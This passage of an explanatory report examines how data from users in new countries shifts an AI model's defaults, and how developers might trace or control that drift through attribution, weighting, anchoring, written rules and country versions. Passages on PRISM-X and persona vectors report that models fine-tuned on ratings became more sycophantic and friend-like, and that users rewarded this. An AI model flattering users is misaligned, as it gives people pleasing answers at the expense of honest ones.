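Comparing a single release with its twin also leaves out what the new users changed in earlier releases. In the caution example with b = 0.6, the second release after the launch gives cautious answers 67.2% of the time. A twin that learned only from existing users in that round would do so 75.2% of the time, eight points more. But if the company had never launched in Ethiopia, the share would still be 80%, so the launch has lowered it by 12.8 points. The other 4.8 points come through the previous release, which the Ethiopian data had already changed. Measuring the total effect would require a separate line of models, with its own users, from the launch onwards.

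Removing one country's data can also exaggerate that country's role. Suppose two new countries each supply 21% of the votes on family letters, and both favour the indirect draft as strongly as the Ethiopians in the earlier example. Their combined 42% passes the 40% tipping point, and the model's default flips. If the developer removes either country's votes, the other country's share is only 27% and the default flips back. Either experiment alone would suggest that the removed country had caused the whole change, although it needed the other country's votes to pass the tipping point.

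### Searching the training data for the cause

Training-data attribution tries to find the responsible examples without training the model again. The classic tool is the influence function, which estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example, z, counted slightly more:

$$\text{influence}(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta)$$

Here f is the behaviour of interest, such as the log probability of the blunt draft, and ℓ is the loss on the example. ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights θ that raises f or ℓ fastest. H describes how the total loss curves around the current weights. For a model with eight billion weights, H has 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

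*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that the resulting estimates can be brittle. It also describes OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the training data for passages matching a model's output word for word. A match shows text the model could have been trained on, but not what caused the output. A change in manners, such as a gentler way to refuse an uncle, might not match any passage.

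Influence functions usually trace one particular answer back to training examples, and they can favour examples with similar wording over those with a similar meaning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) instead traces a concept, represented as a direction in the model's internal activity. A simpler version that uses small classifiers called probes performed about as well as the classic method and ran more than ten times faster. A developer could apply it to a concept such as indirectness towards elders and check whether Ethiopian chats had more influence on average than other chats about family.

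Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers presented in 2025, use similar directions for character traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can build one from nothing more than a description of the trait. It collects the model's internal activity, h, on replies that show the trait and on replies that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

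$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

The further a reply's activity lies in the direction v, the more strongly the reply expresses the trait. The Anthropic team also used persona vectors to flag samples in real chat data that would shift a model's traits. To screen a batch of Ethiopian chats for deference, a developer could score the replies in the chats and the current model's own replies to the same prompts. If the replies in the chats scored much higher, training on them would probably make the model more deferential.

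These scores are predictions and can be wrong when the effect of some examples depends on the rest of the training data. For instance, the poisoned data that Clarke and colleagues tested had an effect only after they added clean data. A developer can use the scores to choose which examples to remove, but would still have to train a twin model without those examples to confirm the cause.

### What only the developer can see

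Outsiders can run panels, test for silent changes and train twins of open models, but only the developer can remove the Ethiopian chats from ChatGPT's training data. The developer also has the older versions of the model and knows what else changed in each release, such as a filter, a system prompt or the weight on users' ratings. Without that information, outsiders can't rule out other explanations for a change that follows a launch.

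Public chats can partly replace private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), two OpenAI researchers had five of the company's models write new replies in about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's own traffic. For three recent models, the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, even though the chats date from 2023 and 2024. The errors were far larger for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which WildChat hardly covers.

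Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, but this adds only a little error. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the software that graded the replies, the average error on misbehaviour they class as misalignment rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But an error of that size would still hide most drift. In the caution example, the share of direct answers only doubles, from 20% to 40%, over the entire drift.

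WildChat also can't show what people in a newly opened market ask for. OpenAI's replay study reported only totals, without releasing anyone's chats, and a company could publish rates by country and language in the same way. Anthropic's figures on Claude's values by language cover two weeks in May 2026. If Anthropic repeated the measurement after every release, outsiders could see how those values shift in each language, but they would still need Anthropic to tell them whose chats it had trained on.

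## Can developers control it, and what does each method cost?

Developers can slow the drift, confine it to one country or stop it. But none of their methods can separate wanted changes from unwanted ones unless someone decides whose preferences should count. Most of the evidence comes from small models.

### Counting some data more than others

A developer can give each country's data a chosen weight in training. Suppose Ethiopians supply 10% of the votes on family letters, and the developer wants them to have 30% of the influence. Each Ethiopian vote then has to count 3.86 times as much as any other. This costs precision, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. If w_i is the weight of vote i, the weighted votes are only as informative as

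$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equally weighted ones, so 1,000 votes are worth about 692. A mistaken or hostile Ethiopian rating also counts 3.86 times.

A cap limits a country's influence by discarding some of its data. If Ethiopians cast half the votes on family letters, capping their share at 35% discards 46% of their votes. In the earlier two-draft example with τ = 0.1, the model would then write the direct draft 73% of the time. With a cap of 45%, it would do so 27% of the time, so the choice of cap determines which draft the model usually writes. Developers have to cap each topic separately because a country's share of the votes varies by topic.

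No way of weighting data from different countries is neutral. Weighting by use favours countries where the assistant is already popular, and weighting by population favours India. Weighting every country equally would make one Estonian count about as much as a thousand Indians. None of these choices corrects for who uses the assistant within a country, so giving Indian data more weight would mostly give more weight to young Indians.

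Filtering removes examples before training. Developers need it to remove spam and praise of dangerous answers, but it is a crude way to control drift. Dropping every comparison in which new users disagreed with the existing reward model would prevent much of the drift, but it would also remove Hanna's correction and most of what the model could learn from the new users.

The opposite filter doesn't work well on its own either. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained reward models for seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa, on comparisons from PRISM. In some runs they kept only the comparisons in which a country's raters disagreed with a "global" reward model, one trained on broad data. They also tried giving strong disagreements less weight:

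$$W = \min\left(e^{\,(r(y_+) - r(y_-))/\beta},\; 1\right)$$

Here r is the global model's score, y₊ is the reply the rater chose, y₋ is the one they rejected, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. The table shows how often the resulting models correctly predicted the choices of other people from the same country, averaged over the seven countries.

| Training data for the country's reward model | OpenAssistant (small) | Tülu 3 (8 billion weights) |
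|---|---|---|
| None (the global model itself) | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All the country's comparisons | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Only disagreements with the global model | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| All comparisons, weighted | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Mainly disagreements, weighted and tuned | 63.4% | 61.8% |

Training only on disagreements made both models worse than guessing, probably because they learned to reverse their judgements even where people everywhere agree. Weighting fixed this. With the small model, combining the two methods worked better than training on all the data. With Tülu 3, the best method improved on the unmodified global model by less than half a percentage point.

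The weighting would also discount much of Hanna's feedback. With β = 1, if the global model scores the blunt draft two points above the one she chose, her choice gets 14% of the normal weight. Oh and colleagues reason that a strong disagreement is more likely to be an error or an extreme view. That may be true on average, but the global model wouldn't distinguish either from a real difference in manners.

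### Learning only as much as the feedback supports

A correction that is right for one user can be wrong as a general rule. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, SLIFT, that splits a user's follow-up message into separate points and determines how widely each should apply.

A point is a fix if every reply that fully satisfies the original request also satisfies that point, as with correcting a factual error. It is a refinement if only some of those replies satisfy it, as with a request for an analogy from the kitchen. The model learns nothing from points that are unclear, contradictory or unrelated.

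SLIFT then trains two adapters and leaves the model's own weights frozen. A "generalist" adapter learns the fixes as new default behaviour by minimising

$$D(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{fix}}) + \lambda\, D(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}})$$

where D measures the distance between two sets of probabilities for the next token. The frozen model produces p_fix when it can see the fixes and p_old when it can't, so the λ term discourages changes that no fix called for. A "specialist" adapter then reads the request and the generalist's reply, and either leaves the reply alone or suggests a refinement.

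In real chats, Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the points as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as nothing to learn. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised the score of Ministral 3, a model with 14 billion weights, from 49.8 to 53.2. The score reached only 51.1 when Li and colleagues also let refinements change the default, which applied one user's conditional advice to everyone.

Real feedback helped less than simulated feedback. Half of the real chats contained fully usable feedback, compared with 97% of the simulated ones, and Ministral's win rate on new requests from real users rose by about one percentage point. SLIFT's updates cost less than ordinary fine-tuning or DPO, but more than self-distillation from the whole message. Every answer also needs an extra check, and in some tests nearly a fifth of Ministral's answers needed rewriting.

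The frozen model would probably classify Hanna's request for a gentler letter as a refinement, which would leave the default in Ohio unchanged. But to many Ethiopians, a blunt refusal to an elder may be a bad letter, which would make her request a fix. The old model's norms therefore determine which corrections are treated as universal and which as local. The specialist also has to infer when her advice applies from the request and the draft, with no country label. Li and colleagues tested general tasks and instruction-following, not manners or values.

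### Anchoring to an old model

The usual penalty for moving away from a reference model can also limit drift, but over many releases its effect depends on whether developers keep the same reference.

In the caution example, the old model's share of cautious answers is 0.8, the pooled signal is 0.6, a is 0.4 and b is 0.6. Suppose each release balances fitting the new data against staying close to a reference level x_ref, with a penalty of strength λ:

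$$x_{t+1} = \arg\min_x \Big[(x - as - bx_t)^2 + \lambda\,(x - x_{\text{ref}})^2\Big] = \frac{as + bx_t + \lambda x_{\text{ref}}}{1+\lambda}$$

This table is an illustration calculated from the simple retraining recursion with λ = 0.4. Nobody has measured these values on a real assistant.

| Release | No penalty | Penalty for leaving the fixed old model | Penalty for leaving the latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
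| At launch | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.672 | 0.718 | 0.702 |
| 3 | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.673 |
| 4 | 0.626 | 0.703 | 0.652 |
| Eventually | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Both penalties have the same effect on the first release, because at that point the latest release is the old model. With a fixed reference, and a + b = 1 as here, the drift ends at

$$x^* = \frac{as + \lambda x_0}{a + \lambda} = \frac{0.24 + 0.32}{0.8} = 0.70$$

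This is a weighted average of the users' signal and the old model's level, x₀. If the reference moves with every release, the penalty delays the final result but doesn't change it. A developer who always anchors to the latest version could therefore believe the model is under control while it drifts all the way to 60%.

A fixed anchor also resists changes that all users want. At λ = 0.4, only half of any lasting change in the signal eventually reaches the model. Limiting the drift in the example to two percentage points would take a λ of 3.6, which would let only a tenth through. If doctors found that a common combination of medicines was safer than they had thought, and all users wanted fewer warnings about it, the model would barely change. A developer could use a strong anchor for medical advice and a weak one for letters, but would first have to decide which topics should be allowed to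 change.

### Written rules

A developer can also write rules for how the model should behave and have a grader, usually another language model, score how well replies follow them. Training then combines these scores with users' ratings, so a reply that users like can still get a low combined score. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec.

The Spec contains hard rules, which users can't override, and defaults, which they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* explains that defaults on truthfulness and objectivity give way only to explicit instructions, and "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Defaults on tone and style can change with the context. The manners of Hanna's letter are a matter of tone and style, so the Spec does little to prevent them from drifting, but it also does little to prevent a model from learning from her.

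Models don't follow the Spec perfectly. OpenAI explains that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers elsewhere. Training on users' ratings can make a model follow a rule less closely, as Meta's trial with heart reactions suggests.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company dropped much of its detailed style guidance and added a default about following relevant social norms. If a letter mentions no country, a grader would have to guess whose norms are relevant, and it has its own cultural defaults.

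In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Users from different countries are most likely to disagree about those difficult cases.

Rules take a lot of staff time, and dozens of people at OpenAI have written parts of the Spec. Rules also work only for problems somebody has foreseen. Before Meta's trial, probably nobody would have written a rule against saying goodbye too often.

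### Tests and rollback

Release tests can catch some of what training gets wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals use a small number of example scenarios to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by new rules. A few examples can reveal that a model ignores a rule, but they are too few to detect a fall in cautious answers from 80% to 78%.

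If a release fails, the developer can restore the previous one, which took OpenAI about 24 hours in April 2025. But a rollback doesn't change what users want. Suppose the developer in the caution example, with no anchor, rejects any model that is cautious less than 70% of the time. The second release is cautious 67.2% of the time, so the developer restores the first, at 72%. Retraining on the restored model's data gives 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.672 again. Unless the developer changes the data, the reward or the penalty, it has to keep the old release and lose any improvements in the new one.

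### A separate version for each country

If each country has its own version of the model, Ethiopian data can change the replies Ethiopians get without changing anybody else's. The developer can make these versions by training a reward model or an adapter for each country, or just by describing the country in the system prompt.

The country reward models that Oh and colleagues trained stayed close to the mainstream. When a country's raters disagreed with the global model, the tuned version of the small model matched the raters only 29% of the time. Training only on disagreements raised this to 63% but ruined overall accuracy. Oh and colleagues warn that a high match rate in these cases can be a sign of bias. But their tuned model for Mexico contradicted Mexican raters in 59% of these cases, so it is doubtful that it represents Mexico well.

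Oh and colleagues' method also brought the small model's scores closer to survey answers in Chile, Mexico and Canada, but not in Australia. They tested this only in countries where the method had already done well. The training data were entirely in English, and a country needed only slightly more than 20 raters to qualify. They acknowledge that treating a country as one group can hide its minorities, and that the same technique could produce propaganda tailored to a region.

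Tailoring may also add less than expected. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries, returned after two years to compare four versions of Llama without knowing which was which.

| Version | Share of trials in which its first reply was the favourite | Rating compared with the generic model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with each person's own preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 |
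| Fine-tuned on everyone's pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Given a prompt describing the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of people, and adapting to the individual added little. The prompts did worse than no prompt, largely because they shortened replies. Both fine-tuned versions also became more sycophantic and behaved more like a friend, which participants rewarded. These ratings measure what people like in a short chat, averaged across all participants.

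Kirk and colleagues also asked participants how acceptable they found different kinds of personalisation. Methods based on explicit choices, such as rating replies, scored 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits scored 53. An assistant that asked Hanna how she writes to her elders would probably be more welcome than one that guessed from her location. Asking would also suit Ethiopians who prefer the blunt letter, whose preference a national version would miss.

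Every country version needs its own tests. At the earlier estimate of $1,060 for a large panel, testing 100 versions would cost about $106,000 per release. A leading developer can easily afford that once a quarter, but on a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, testing would cost about half a million dollars a day.

### What OpenAI lets countries change

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to build data centres abroad and offer localised versions of ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* reported that one of the big questions was how far the company would customise ChatGPT.

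OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which uses local curricula and teaching methods. In every deployment, OpenAI won't allow its models to enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them to manipulate people on a large scale or erode participation in civic life. It also promises to protect privacy.

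OpenAI makes further promises for its consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the reply must indicate what kind of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added.

This policy would allow a gentler letter to Hanna's uncle, because that changes only the letter's tone. But the policy covers deliberate changes for a particular country, so it wouldn't prevent drift in a model that everyone shares.

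The policy also has two large gaps. First, in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) bars localisation from overriding anything above the lowest level of its rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government can therefore get content removed by passing a law, although users should be told. Second, OpenAI encourages developers on its API and administrators of organisations' accounts to follow the consumer promises, but doesn't require it, so a version built for a ministry or a school system might not follow them.

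On the day OpenAI published the policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company chaired by the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government. This version would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

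Albergotti's sources described a version fine-tuned from the existing model, because training a new one would cost too much. Ordinary users in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT and would see a notice when Emirati law forbids an answer. In November 2026, Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI on government services and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026).

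Other arrangements give governments different amounts of control. The agreement that OpenAI announced with Chile in November covers AI in public administration, training for civil servants and help for startups. China's approval rules give its government much more control. A country can also build its own model, as the UAE has done with Jais 3, which a university and a company in Abu Dhabi developed to handle Arabic dialects (Arafa 2026, *Talking your language*). OpenAI argues, correctly, that few countries can build a leading model themselves, but it also profits from selling them the alternative.

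### Whose values should the model follow?

Some people think it is overdue for models to represent users in new countries, because the existing defaults already favour some people's values over others', as Zhang and colleagues found in their five-country study. If Ethiopian data makes an assistant gentler with elders, they would say the change corrects an old bias, and that resisting it as drift treats the American default as natural.

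This is a good argument for listening to Ethiopians, but a weaker one for letting their usage data change the model unchecked. The data over-represents young people and, in some countries, men, and users give high ratings to flattery as well as to good manners. A deliberate survey would represent Ethiopians better than their thumbs-up ratings do.

Others want a universal minimum with local variation above it, which is roughly OpenAI's approach. People who disagree about how to write to an uncle can still agree that an assistant shouldn't help with torture or lie about medicine. However, somebody has to decide what belongs in the minimum, and many disputes are over borderline cases. For example, a user might ask whether a wife should get her husband's permission before taking a job. Some people would consider this a matter of local custom, and others a matter of basic rights.

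Critics of localisation fear that "local values" will mean the values of a majority or a government. The reported hopes for the Emirati version support this fear. An assistant that accurately reflects national opinion would not help a gay user in a country that bans discussion of gay rights.

Refusing to adapt would leave the decision with a few American companies, and a government that disliked the result could promote a model with fewer safeguards. Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, partly because people will be able to run open models on their phones. This would mainly help people who know how to install one.

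OpenAI doesn't expect more capable models to settle these disputes, since greater intelligence isn't enough to determine which trade-offs between values are right. It collects public comments on the Model Spec through feedback forms and a programme called collective alignment, and says it has made many changes as a result. But people who volunteer comments probably aren't typical of their countries.

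A representative panel would be better and needn't be very expensive. Kirk and colleagues paid their participants £12 an hour for sessions averaging 52 minutes. At that rate, holding one session with each of 1,000 people in 100 countries would cost about £1 million, plus recruitment and translation. The developer would still have to decide how to combine the participants' answers and what to do for people who are always outvoted.

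Developers who freeze the model are still choosing whose preferences it follows. In the caution example, a frozen model stays at 80%, which is what the existing users want and 40 percentage points above what the new users want. A model at 60% is 20 points from each group's preferred level. The anchored model, at 70%, is 10 points from the existing users' level and 30 from the new users'. Freezing gives all the influence to the people who came first, and to the annotators and staff who shaped the original model. If the existing users later changed their minds, the frozen model wouldn't adapt to them either.
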